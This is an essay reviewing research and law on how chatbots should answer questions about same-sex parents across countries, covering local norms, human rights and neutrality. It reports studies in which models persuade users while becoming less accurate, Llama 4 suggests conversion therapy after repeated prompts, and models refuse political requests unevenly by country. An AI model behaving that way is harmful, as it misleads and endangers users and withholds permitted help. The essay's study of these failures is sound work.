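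The experiment closest to same-sex parenting is about transgender rights. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,877 Americans to either a short conversation with GPT-4o or no conversation. They told the model to argue for transgender rights by appealing to each person's moral values, such as fairness or respect for authority. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 of a standard deviation, depending on the question, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th to 61st. A week later, much of the gain had disappeared. More people dropped out of the conversation group (12.2%) than the comparison group (1.5%), but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

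Deliberate persuasion can have a stronger effect. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is now more persuasive than even elite debaters, including four world champions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that post-training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) notes that some of these effects lasted for weeks. It also cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models swayed people even against their own party, and recognising the bias did little to protect them.

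AI can also sway people without arguing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and votes for felons, while a slanted assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the views in its suggestions. One of the researchers told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that few people realise this kind of software is influencing them.

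Defenders of local norms are therefore right that a worldwide default could move opinion in countries that never chose it. But the same evidence counts against replacing it with a national default. A chatbot that told every Nigerian that gay couples make bad parents would push undecided and dissenting people towards the majority view, and a government that required developers to post-train a model to do this might get a more persuasive and less accurate model. The size of either effect in Nigeria is unknown, as no published experiment appears to have tested whether chatbots change views of same-sex parents in a country where most people disapprove of them.

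### Whose norms are the country's?

Gabriel's point about consent also applies within a country. If it is wrong to impose a Californian moral doctrine on Nigerians who never agreed to it, it is hard to see why a chatbot may impose the majority's doctrine on Nigerians who disagree with it. A defender of following local norms could reply that a majority of one's fellow citizens has an authority that a foreign company lacks. This is true of laws, because a country needs one set for everyone. But a chatbot can give different people different answers, so it doesn't have to impose one group's doctrine on the rest.

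The reply is even weaker where citizens have little say in government. The version of ChatGPT planned for the United Arab Emirates would reflect the monarchy's wishes, which may not match those of the people living there.

Varshney recognizes the problem of who speaks for a tradition. The paper's proposal draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties everyone shares, such as telling the truth and not harming others, from duties that depend on a person's situation. Varshney acknowledges that critics associate the same tradition with caste and the oppression of women, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify attacks on Muslims and laws against them. A government that called gay parents a Western import could use these arguments to justify similar treatment of them.

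The situational duties are also much more personal than any national norm. They depend on someone's family, skills, relationships and position, so different people need different codes. On this reading, the decolonial argument gives a model reason to consider the particular Nigerian who is asking, but hardly any reason to give that person the average Nigerian's opinion.

Majorities also change, as Japan's did on same-sex parents between the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos surveys. A model that followed majority opinion would have had to stop supporting same-sex parents, although nothing about the families had changed. But it would probably have missed the shift, since models' information about national opinion tends to be years out of date. And because chatbots influence opinion, a model that kept repeating an old majority view might help preserve that majority.

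Gay people live in all of these countries, and some have children. They have the most to lose from a model that adopts a hostile majority's view, and often have the fewest other people to ask. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which takes cultural differences seriously, argues that pluralism need not mean relativism and that developers should keep values that at least don't preclude liberty and pluralism. It also concedes that when values truly conflict, designing a model means choosing between them. Giving a model a different default answer about adoption in each country is such a choice, and it goes against the gay people the question is about.

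### Advice can change when the verdict doesn't

The argument from usefulness holds up better against these objections than the other arguments do, because much of what people want from a chatbot is advice. Suppose two women raising a son ask whether to tell his school that he has two mothers. In Stockholm, the sensible answer is probably yes. In a country that imprisons people for same-sex relationships, the same answer could ruin their lives. There, the model should explain the law, ask who else might find out and help them think about whom they can trust. It can do this without telling them that they are worse parents than a couple in Stockholm.

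Early chatbots often overlooked the dangers users faced in their own societies. Lissak, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, studied how ChatGPT, Bard and other models of the time answered queer young people. ChatGPT was warm and accepting, and told them that same-sex attraction is normal. But when a boy who said he was from Afghanistan asked whether to tell his school friends about his sexual orientation, it didn't mention that he could face the death penalty.

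When a girl said she was an ultra-Orthodox Jew, ChatGPT tailored its answer to her background, which in a way made the answer worse. It suggested that she talk to a trusted rabbi or another religious leader with experience of the subject. Lissak and colleagues point out that religious leaders in her community might send her to conversion therapy, which research has linked to low self-esteem and suicide. ChatGPT's advice reflected that she was religious without accounting for this risk.

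The team also had three queer evaluators rate answers to 80 posts from a Reddit forum for LGBT teenagers. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT scored 0.86 for safety, compared with 0.55 for the most popular human reply. For taking account of the writer's personal and cultural circumstances, ChatGPT scored only 0.31 and the human replies 0.11. These last two scores are misleadingly low, because an answer got zero whenever an evaluator thought that circumstances were irrelevant to the post. A prompt with a list of dos and don'ts raised ChatGPT's scores to 0.40 for circumstances and 0.91 for safety.

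Lissak and colleagues expected ChatGPT's answers to be less accepting in Hebrew, Russian and Arabic, but found no notable difference when they translated their cases. ChatGPT's advice was poorly adapted to the user's surroundings. In the 2024 experiment with hostile statements, it made the opposite mistake of becoming less supportive only because of a religious label.

Newer models may do better. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a review, describes a test that used questions about a possible HIV infection, written as if they came from people of 14 different identities. ChatGPT 4.0 was more likely than version 3.5 to mention stigma to gay, lesbian and transgender users and to direct them to services that would treat them well. This comparison is also old by now, and it didn't vary the user's country.

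Safety advice is not always easy to separate from moral judgment. Advice to stay quiet can sound like agreement that the parents have something to be ashamed of, and a model that gave it to every user in a Muslim country would frighten people who are safe. One check is to ask whether the model would still tell the two mothers to hide if their neighbours disapproved of them but there was no danger. If it would, it is presenting the neighbours' moral judgment as safety advice.

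Some people also want to live by their community's rules. The ultra-Orthodox girl may care more about staying close to her family than about coming out, and dismissing this would be as careless as sending her to the rabbi. But these would be her own priorities, which a model can't infer from her country or religion. Lissak and colleagues recommend that a chatbot ask questions gently, at the user's pace, before giving advice. The version of ChatGPT they tested asked no follow-up questions.

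## Should a model apply human rights standards everywhere?

A chatbot can adapt much of its advice to a user's society, but few people think it should do so without limit. Supporters of the human rights position would stop it from endorsing the denial of someone's rights. Vicsek and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT and Bard in 2024, point out that calls for culturally sensitive chatbots often use harmless examples, such as dinner times and tipping. Customs about gay people are different because following them can hurt someone. Vicsek and colleagues argue that a chatbot should respect cultural beliefs only if this does not lead to human rights violations.

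Answers could still differ in style and emphasis. The same researchers want local LGBTQ+ people to help shape the answers, and want designers to draw on whatever in each culture supports human rights. A chatbot could use Nigerian examples and arguments with a Nigerian user, as long as it never suggested that gay people deserve fewer rights.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) offer human rights as an answer to the worry about imposing foreign values. Iason Gabriel, whose argument about consent supports the case for local norms, co-wrote the paper. The researchers look for an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. They argue that human rights come closest because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer some support for them, and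 because people have claimed these rights in indigenous movements and in the Arab Spring. They treat human rights as a minimum and accept that these rights do not cover everything that matters morally.

A minimum standard that applies everywhere also gives people grounds to criticise their own country's laws. A chatbot that took its standards from national law would have no such grounds to offer people whom that law fails to protect.

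Human rights also give some support for telling people everywhere what research has found about same-sex parents. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to include scientific knowledge, though they have mainly medicine and research in mind. A right that covers medical discoveries should arguably also cover findings about how children of same-sex couples fare.

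### Donnelly's "relative universality"

Both papers rely on the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who defends universal human rights but gives up some of the usual arguments for them. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)*, Donnelly (2006) rejects the claim that most societies have always recognised human rights, arguing that no society, including those of ancient Greece and medieval Europe, widely endorsed equal and inalienable rights for every individual before the seventeenth century. Donnelly also doubts that anyone can show human rights to be part of a single moral code valid at all times.

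Donnelly's own case is more practical. He argues that modern markets and states expose people everywhere to similar threats, and that human rights are the most effective protection anyone has found. Governments have also accepted these rights in law. In May 2006, the six core UN human rights treaties had an average of 166 member states, about 85% of the possible total. Followers of many religions and philosophies now endorse human rights too, for reasons of their own. These rights are "relative" because these conditions depend on history and could change.

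Donnelly has six complaints about normative cultural relativism:

- It treats "traditional" as if it meant "right", although few people think their values are binding just because they are common.
- It assumes that a value from one place cannot apply in another, as if societies never learned from each other.
- It has no answer to a culture whose values are intolerant or even genocidal.
- It confuses what people value with what others have forced them to tolerate.
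- It often describes an idealised past.
- It treats a culture as uniform and fixed, when its members constantly argue about it.

The complaint about force matters most for same-sex parents. In a country that imprisons gay people, their silence is poor evidence that they share the majority's values. A chatbot trained on what people publish there may also reflect very little of their views.

Donnelly still allows for many national differences. People can agree on a broad right, such as taking part in government, but interpret it differently and implement it through different electoral systems. Some departures from international norms may also be tolerable. Donnelly would be more sympathetic if a society faces unusual threats, if it accepts most other rights and gives serious reasons for the exception, or if the practice is deeply rooted. He thinks a practice should be tolerated less the more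 coercive it is.

These tests don't always give a clear answer. In 2006, Donnelly thought that forbidding Muslims to leave their religion was "probably" compatible with religious freedom, though executing them for it was not. Donnelly added in the published version, *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007), that this argument probably conceded too much to relativism. A developer applying the same tests to adoption law could expect similar trouble.

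Donnelly argues that a state violates gay people's rights if it refuses to protect them from violence because it considers them immoral, or if it imprisons them for consensual sex. But Donnelly also wrote that international human rights law did not prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation. The main texts don't mention sexual orientation, and the view that the phrase "other status" covered it was widely accepted only in Europe and a few other countries.

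That description was open to dispute even then, and UN bodies have since gone further. But it shows a weakness in using Donnelly's theory to settle the adoption question. If human rights are universal because most of the world accepts them, the theory strongly supports protecting gay people from violence but gives much less support to joint adoption by same-sex couples, which only about 40 countries allow.

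### What human rights law requires

No UN treaty gives anyone a right to adopt. The Convention on the Rights of the Child does not require states to permit adoption, but those that do must put the child's interests first. The Convention also recognises *kafalah*, an Islamic form of guardianship. The UN conventions on women and on people with disabilities require equal treatment in adoption where national law provides for it. None of these treaties mentions sexual orientation.

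UN committees have interpreted general bans on discrimination as covering sexual orientation. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Human Rights Committee read the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights this way and found that Tasmania's laws against sex between men breached it. *Bracketing Sexuality* (Saiz, 2004) describes the next decade at the UN as one of both development and denial. The Human Rights Committee later applied the principle to partners' benefits but not to marriage, according to the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Table 4*. The committee on economic and social rights has also read "other status" as including sexual orientation. These interpretations carry authority, but they don't bind states as a court judgment would.

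The leading European case on adoption is the European Court of Human Rights' *E.B. v. France* (2008). E.B., a nursery school teacher who lived with another woman, applied in 1998 to adopt as a single person, which French law allowed. Officials praised her abilities but rejected her application, partly because the child would have no father figure and partly because her partner seemed uninvolved. PinkNews' *Euro Court rules gay couples eligible to adopt* (2008) reprints a press release reporting that the Court ruled for E.B. by ten votes to seven. The headline overstates the ruling, because the case concerned a single applicant. The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to adopt, but since France let single people apply, it could not reject an applicant for being a lesbian without what the Court called "particularly convincing and weighty reasons".

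*X and Others v. Austria* (2013) concerned two women raising a son born to one of them in 1995. The Washington Blade (2013) reported that the Court found Austria's ban on second-parent adoption by same-sex couples discriminatory. The finding rested on a narrow comparison with unmarried different-sex couples. Austria let an unmarried man adopt his female partner's child, so it had to treat an unmarried woman in the same position equally. The Court found no discrimination in comparison with married couples.

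A French couple had lost a year earlier, in *Gas and Dubois v. France*, because France also refused this kind of adoption to unmarried different-sex couples. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, criticises that comparison. Different-sex couples could avoid the restriction by marrying, but France did not yet allow two women to marry. These rulings require equal access to whatever a state already offers, so a state can still exclude same-sex couples if it lets only married couples adopt and only a man and a woman marry.

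The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used broader reasoning in *Atala Riffo and Daughters v. Chile* (2012). It ruled that Chile had discriminated against a mother who lost custody of her three daughters after she began living with a woman. Chile's courts had speculated about harm to the girls without evidence. The Inter-American Court also rejected the argument that a lack of consensus in some countries could justify restricting the rights of sexual minorities. A chatbot that followed this reasoning could not treat majority disapproval as a reason to call gay people worse parents.

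In Advisory Opinion OC-24/17, issued in 2017, the same court told states to open every existing legal institution for couples, including marriage, to same-sex couples. Costa Rica had asked about name changes and couples' property rights, so the opinion does not decide an adoption dispute, though its reasoning seems to apply to adoption too. Ecuador's new rule that single adopters must be heterosexual looks very hard to reconcile with the Chilean ruling.

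Recent European decisions are mixed. According to PILA's *ECtHR Finds Poland Violated Child’s Rights* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found on 2 July 2026 that Poland had violated a child's rights by refusing to register a British birth certificate naming two mothers. The Court declared a similar application inadmissible because the refusal had made no practical difference to that family. In an Italian case, it found that annulling a birth certificate naming two mothers did not violate the right to family life. Italy's highest appeal court had noted that the second mother could apply to adopt the child, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR*. Italy's Constitutional Court went further in May 2025 and allowed two women who had used fertility treatment abroad to be recognised as parents from birth.

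Legislators don't always follow the courts. ILGA-Europe's *Rainbow Digest April 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ukraine's parliament gave initial approval to a civil code that would limit "de facto family unions" to different-sex couples and override court decisions recognising same-sex families.

Many governments reject the view that human rights treaties cover sexual orientation. The UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on sexual orientation in 2011 by 23 votes to 19, with Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Uganda among those against. *The development and status of sexual orientation discrimination* (McGoldrick, 2016) discusses how international bodies might manage these divisions. The opponents have a serious legal argument. They joined treaties that don't mention sexual orientation, and probably saw no need to record an objection to a duty they didn't think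 existed. The usual reply is that treaties also protect people against forms of discrimination that the drafters overlooked. *Sexual Orientation and International Law* adds that sexuality is no more complex than race or religion, on which international organisations have agreed.

The table runs from the most settled issues to the most disputed.

| Issue | Legal position | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|---|
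| Violence against gay people | Everyone has a right to life and security | Few states reject the principle openly, though some allow executions for gay sex |
| Prison for consensual sex | Breaches the UN covenant on civil and political rights | 65 UN member states still criminalise it |
| Loss of custody over a parent's orientation | Discrimination, under *Atala Riffo* | Strong in the Americas and Europe, weak elsewhere |
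| Adoption by one person, or of a partner's child | States must offer it equally to people in comparable situations | Binding in Europe |
| Recognition of two mothers or two fathers | Depends on the child's situation and the alternatives available | Still developing |
| Joint adoption | No UN treaty or judgment of either regional court requires it | About 40 countries allow it |

A chatbot applying human rights standards could therefore be blunt with a user who wants gay parents beaten or imprisoned. If another user opposes joint adoption by same-sex couples, it could explain the rulings on equal treatment, but it would be wrong to say that international law already requires countries to allow such adoptions.

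### Do less Western models violate more rights?

Some researchers fear that making models less Western will also make them worse on human rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. They then ranked the countries by how closely each model matched them, and checked whether this ranking correlated with a ranking of how WEIRD the countries are. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

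The researchers asked three models whether each answer conflicted with any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the models flagged it for the same article.

| Model | Correlation with Western countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
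| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This range is the gap in percentage points between those two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD model, was almost level with Qwen and did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. On a simple average, BLOOM and Qwen had 1.3 points more violations than the other three models under the Universal Declaration, but 1.4 points fewer under the ASEAN declaration.

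GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter. The reason may be better post-training rather than Western values, but five models are too few to tell which.

The judging is also weak. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were both tested and used as judges, so each voted on its own answers. To check the judging, two of the researchers classified 150 answers and asked an expert to settle their disagreements. The models' judgments matched the resulting classifications 91% of the time. But a judge that never flagged a violation would have been right about 86% of the time, if violations were about as common in this sample as in the full results. The 9% error rate is also more than twice the largest gap between models under the Universal Declaration.

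Most of the judges' mistakes came on answers that the researchers themselves disagreed about. For example, they disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. Same-sex parenting could easily cause the same difficulty. In one published example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that elections often exclude opposition candidates. The judges wrongly counted this as a violation of political rights, because reporting an abuse is different from endorsing it.

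More worryingly, Llama-3 and BLOOM gave answers agreeing that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". But the study reports no separate result for the survey's statement on same-sex parents, so the study is weak evidence that a less Western model would treat them worse.

The language of a question may matter more than how Western the model is. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* tested eleven models on 144 invented cases in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. Answers were scored from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5 scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. On a sample of 20 cases, nine of the eleven models gave free-text answers that differed significantly from four people's judgments,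 usually by accepting more restrictions.

This study also used a model, GPT-4.1, as the judge, and the same model had written the cases. The check on the judge was more informative, though. Two people scored 100 answers and gave the same score only 56% of the time, but the judge differed from either person by two or more points on just four answers. A developer who wanted to apply one human rights standard everywhere would first have to make its models consistent across languages.

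### Do human rights carry Western priorities?

Donnelly quotes the legal scholar Makau Mutua, who sees human rights as a continuation of "the Eurocentric colonial project". The eleven-model study gives this criticism some support, because the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. The United States, which has never ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights, has similar priorities. A Nigerian could reasonably object to a chatbot that lectures them about adoption but accepts a government's cuts to health care access.

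Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but argue that the committee behind the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that people have often invoked human rights to oppose colonial rule. Important rulings on gay people's rights have also come from outside the West. The Asia Pacific Forum cites cases from Nepal, India and the Philippines, and South Africa's Constitutional Court opened joint adoption to same-sex couples before most of Europe did. The West is also divided on human rights, as the Carnegie Council's *Constructing Human Rights in the Age of Globalization* (2003) points out, especially about the United States.

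The reply works well for protection from violence, but less well for joint adoption, on which governments are still divided. Models' neglect of economic rights is a reason to give those rights more weight, but dropping the rights of gay parents would not help a Nigerian who needs health care. Donnelly advises Westerners to be especially careful when defending universal values, because of the history of colonialism. A chatbot could follow that advice by telling a Nigerian about the South African ruling before a French one.

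### Religious freedom and parents' rights

Religious freedom is a human right, and the UN covenant on civil and political rights also protects parents' liberty to give their children a religious and moral education in line with their convictions. A conservative Christian or Muslim could object that a chatbot that condemns their view of the family favors some human rights over others. This objection is strongest when the user is a child, because a parent may not know what the child is learning from the chatbot.

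These rights do protect a user who believes that a child needs a mother and a father. A chatbot should be willing to explain that belief fairly and help a pastor preach about it. But religious freedom doesn't entitle anyone to a chatbot's agreement or to false information about other people's children. In discussing hate speech, Donnelly argues that when two rights conflict, reasonable people can draw the line in different places, as long as they leave both rights meaningful. A chatbot that helps with the sermon and reports the research accurately would do that.

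In *Kjeldsen and Others v. Denmark* (1976), parents objected to compulsory sex education. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them but said schools must teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way and must not indoctrinate pupils. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), it found that Lithuania had violated a writer's freedom of expression by labelling her book of fairy tales harmful to children because some of the tales featured same-sex couples. Together, the cases suggest that a school chatbot may tell children that some families have two mothers but should not tell them that their parents' religion is wicked, although neither case was about chatbots.

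### Who gave companies the authority?

States sign human rights treaties and courts interpret them, so it is fair to ask why OpenAI and Anthropic, which do neither, should decide what human rights require of a user in Georgia or Nigeria. Vicsek and colleagues, who favour the human rights position, admit that human rights law, as courts currently apply it to algorithms, deals badly with harm caused by how a system portrays a group. They also note that the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes private companies unless they act on behalf of governments.

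Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that companies have responsibilities of their own. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, published in 2011, every business should identify, prevent and reduce the risks it creates for people's rights. The principles aren't a treaty, and they don't specify how a chatbot should answer a question about adoption. But a company can't avoid the issue by declining to interpret treaties. Its chatbot will still answer the question, and a hostile answer can do harm whether or not a court would call it a violation.

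A company also needs less authority to report what courts have decided than to say what they should decide. If a user in Warsaw asks whether human rights law entitles two men to adopt a child together, the chatbot should mention the 2026 ruling on birth certificates and say that no court has yet required Poland to allow joint adoption, even if everyone at the company thinks a court should.

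## Can a model be neutral about same-sex parents?

People use "neutrality" for at least four different policies, and a model can follow one while breaking another. A chatbot that reports what courts have decided, without adding what they ought to decide, is neutral in one sense. Many developers would like to handle the whole subject this way so that they don't have to choose between local norms and human rights standards.

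### Four policies with one name

Refusing to answer may not keep a model neutral, because models refuse more often about some countries than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, although every request came from Australia. Some models cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump. The Board could not determine why the refusal rates differed, and it did not ask about families. If models treated questions about same-sex parents the same way, they would refuse more often when asked about countries that restrict discussion of the subject.

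A second policy is to give each side equal space. This seems fair enough for the question of whether two men should be allowed to adopt, where it might mean one paragraph for and one against. But it would give a poorly supported claim as much room as a well-supported one when the question is how children with same-sex parents fare.

A model can also state the facts and withhold a verdict, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models on moral questions. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, doubts that this is enough to make an answer fair, because someone still has to decide which facts matter most and how to interpret them (*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, 2025).

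Under the last policy, a model should give equally good help to people who make opposing requests, such as a pastor who wants a sermon on why children need a mother and a father and a campaigner who wants a speech on why two fathers are enough. Each text would be one-sided, so a model could treat the two requests alike without ever writing a balanced answer. It could also treat them alike by refusing both, so a test has to count refusals separately.

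### Reasons to hold back

A teacher who favours gay adoption influences a few hundred pupils, while a popular model whose answers favour it reaches people in almost every country and may change some of their minds. Stray describes a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models made Americans of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had asked the models to include their own thoughts, but not to persuade anyone.

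A neutral model can still affect people's opinions. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or argue against them. Someone who believes that children of gay couples fail at school ought to change their mind after reading the research. The worry is about a model that adds its own influence on the moral question.

Respect for users' judgment leads to the same policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it makes a more persuasive case for one side. Stray appeals to dignity, arguing that a fair answer includes opposing views because the people who hold them have equal worth, even if the views do not. A lesbian mother might reply that her standing arguably depends on how the chatbot answers, while her opponents' does not.

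Neutral answers may also earn more trust. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Americans judged the political slant of models' answers. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. Companies also have self-interested reasons to pursue neutrality. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

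### GLAAD and the Llama 4 answer

In June 2026, GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns on how the media portray LGBTQ people, published *Build for Everyone*, a framework for AI companies. In it, GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "Neutrality is no longer an option". Her next sentence asks technology leaders to take deliberate steps to make safe products, so she is not mainly discussing whether a chatbot should give its opinion on adoption. But she also objects to training data that present equal rights as "controversial", and that objection would cover an answer that opens by calling gay parenthood a contested question.

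The framework's main case study is GLAAD's April 2025 test of Llama 4, the model Meta wanted to explain both sides of contentious issues. GLAAD's staff wrote the prompts themselves and asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase used both by people struggling with their sexuality and by promoters of conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (Ellerton, 2026) misreports the test, saying that the model recommended conversion therapy to the parent of a child who had just come out. No such parent appears in the test, and the framework mentions one only as a hypothetical example of the harm a health chatbot could do.

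The first press report, Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), was more cautious, reporting that GLAAD had noticed Llama 4 referring to conversion therapy in some answers. GLAAD then posted the wording on social media: "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." According to The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*, the answer included a caveat that the treatment was controversial, and GLAAD said the model had also recommended several providers.

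Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, gave a fuller account to Hendrix (2026), in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. Llama 4 first gave a good answer, warning that conversion therapy is harmful and suggesting supportive organisations such as the Trevor Project. The recommendation came only after the second and third prompts.

The public evidence is therefore a handful of prompts to one model, with no figure for how often the bad answer appeared. The failure is still serious, because every major American medical and mental health organisation has condemned the practice, and a person who keeps asking about unwanted attraction may be the most likely to act on the answer.

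Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the finding. Axios and The Advocate quote only the company's launch announcement. GLAAD points out that Meta's own platform rules prohibit promoting conversion therapy. Meta later made Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, an adviser on political bias in its AI, but Hotspots Magazine reports that this settled a lawsuit over false statements its chatbot made about him. Olson said in 2026 that GLAAD did not know whether Meta's AI still gave such answers.

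Whether conversion therapy works and whether it harms people are factual questions. A model that stated the facts but gave no moral judgment would still have warned the user every time. The case is therefore good evidence against giving both sides equal space on medical questions, but much weaker evidence against neutrality on moral ones.

GLAAD's complaint about the word "controversial" is harder to answer. Two fathers who ask a chatbot about schools don't want to read that some people think they shouldn't have a daughter. A model can often avoid telling them this by raising the moral dispute only when someone asks about it. When someone does ask, the model has to either describe the dispute or pretend there isn't one.

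### The complaint from conservatives

Conservative and religious critics say that chatbots already favour progressive views of the family, though some of their published evidence is thin. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, asked several chatbots whether children should take part in Pride events. ChatGPT answered that there was no universal consensus, and Meta AI said that families usually decide for themselves. The group called ChatGPT's reply a cop-out and preferred Grok, which had questioned the nature of the events. One question to a few chatbots cannot establish a general bias, and the group's complaint was that the answers were too neutral.

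Academic surveys give the critics more support. In the Stanford study, both Democrats and Republicans tended to see the models' answers as leaning left. The tests by Soares, Zhang and their colleagues point the same way, and in Nguyen and Ahmad's work a few models always gave homosexuality the most accepting score. None of these studies reports a result on same-sex parents, but a model that always gives the most accepting answer about homosexuality is unlikely to give neutral answers about gay fathers.

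Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, produced the best-known benchmark from a religious organisation. Its *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 models and scored them on seven aspects of a good life, including faith and spirituality. The best model scored 72 out of 100 overall, and faith was among the weakest areas. The weak faith scores support the complaint that chatbots leave religion out when they give advice. They are only indirect evidence about how chatbots handle questions about the family, because a model could leave faith out of its advice entirely and still describe a Catholic view of adoption fairly when asked.

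Critics also have to separate bias from accuracy. A chatbot that tells a Baptist that children of same-sex couples do about as well as other children is reporting what most reviewers of the research concluded. The critics' better objection is to what the answer emphasizes. Five sentences about school results followed by one about "traditional values" miss the point for someone who believes that every child has a claim to both a mother and a father, even if each sentence is true. GLAAD fears that a neutral answer makes gay families look like a matter of opinion. A badly written answer could do that and also make these critics' moral belief look like a mistake about statistics, which is what they fear.

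### How developers measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, including gender roles and parenting. Each topic had five questions, ranging from angry liberal to neutral to angry conservative. In one set, the neutral question was whether young mothers are happy, and the angry conservative one was why so many young women are "brainwashed" into thinking children are a curse.

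A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions reduced objectivity more than angry conservative ones did, so OpenAI's own data gives some support to the conservative complaint.

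OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If only one answer in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be a tenth of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, one from each political side. The pairs covered 150 topics from American politics and nine kinds of task, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama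 4 66%.

Llama 4, which Meta had promised would articulate both sides, gave noticeably unequal help on about 460 pairs. It also refused most often, at 9%, although Meta had reported refusals below 2% on political and social topics in its own tests. The scores do not show which side a model favoured, so a model that always wrote better essays for liberals could get the same score as one that favoured each side half the time.

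Anthropic used Claude to grade both its own answers and those of competitors, an obvious weakness, so the company also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4, where they applied different ideas of neutrality to the same text. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer made a real argument and the other only noted that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

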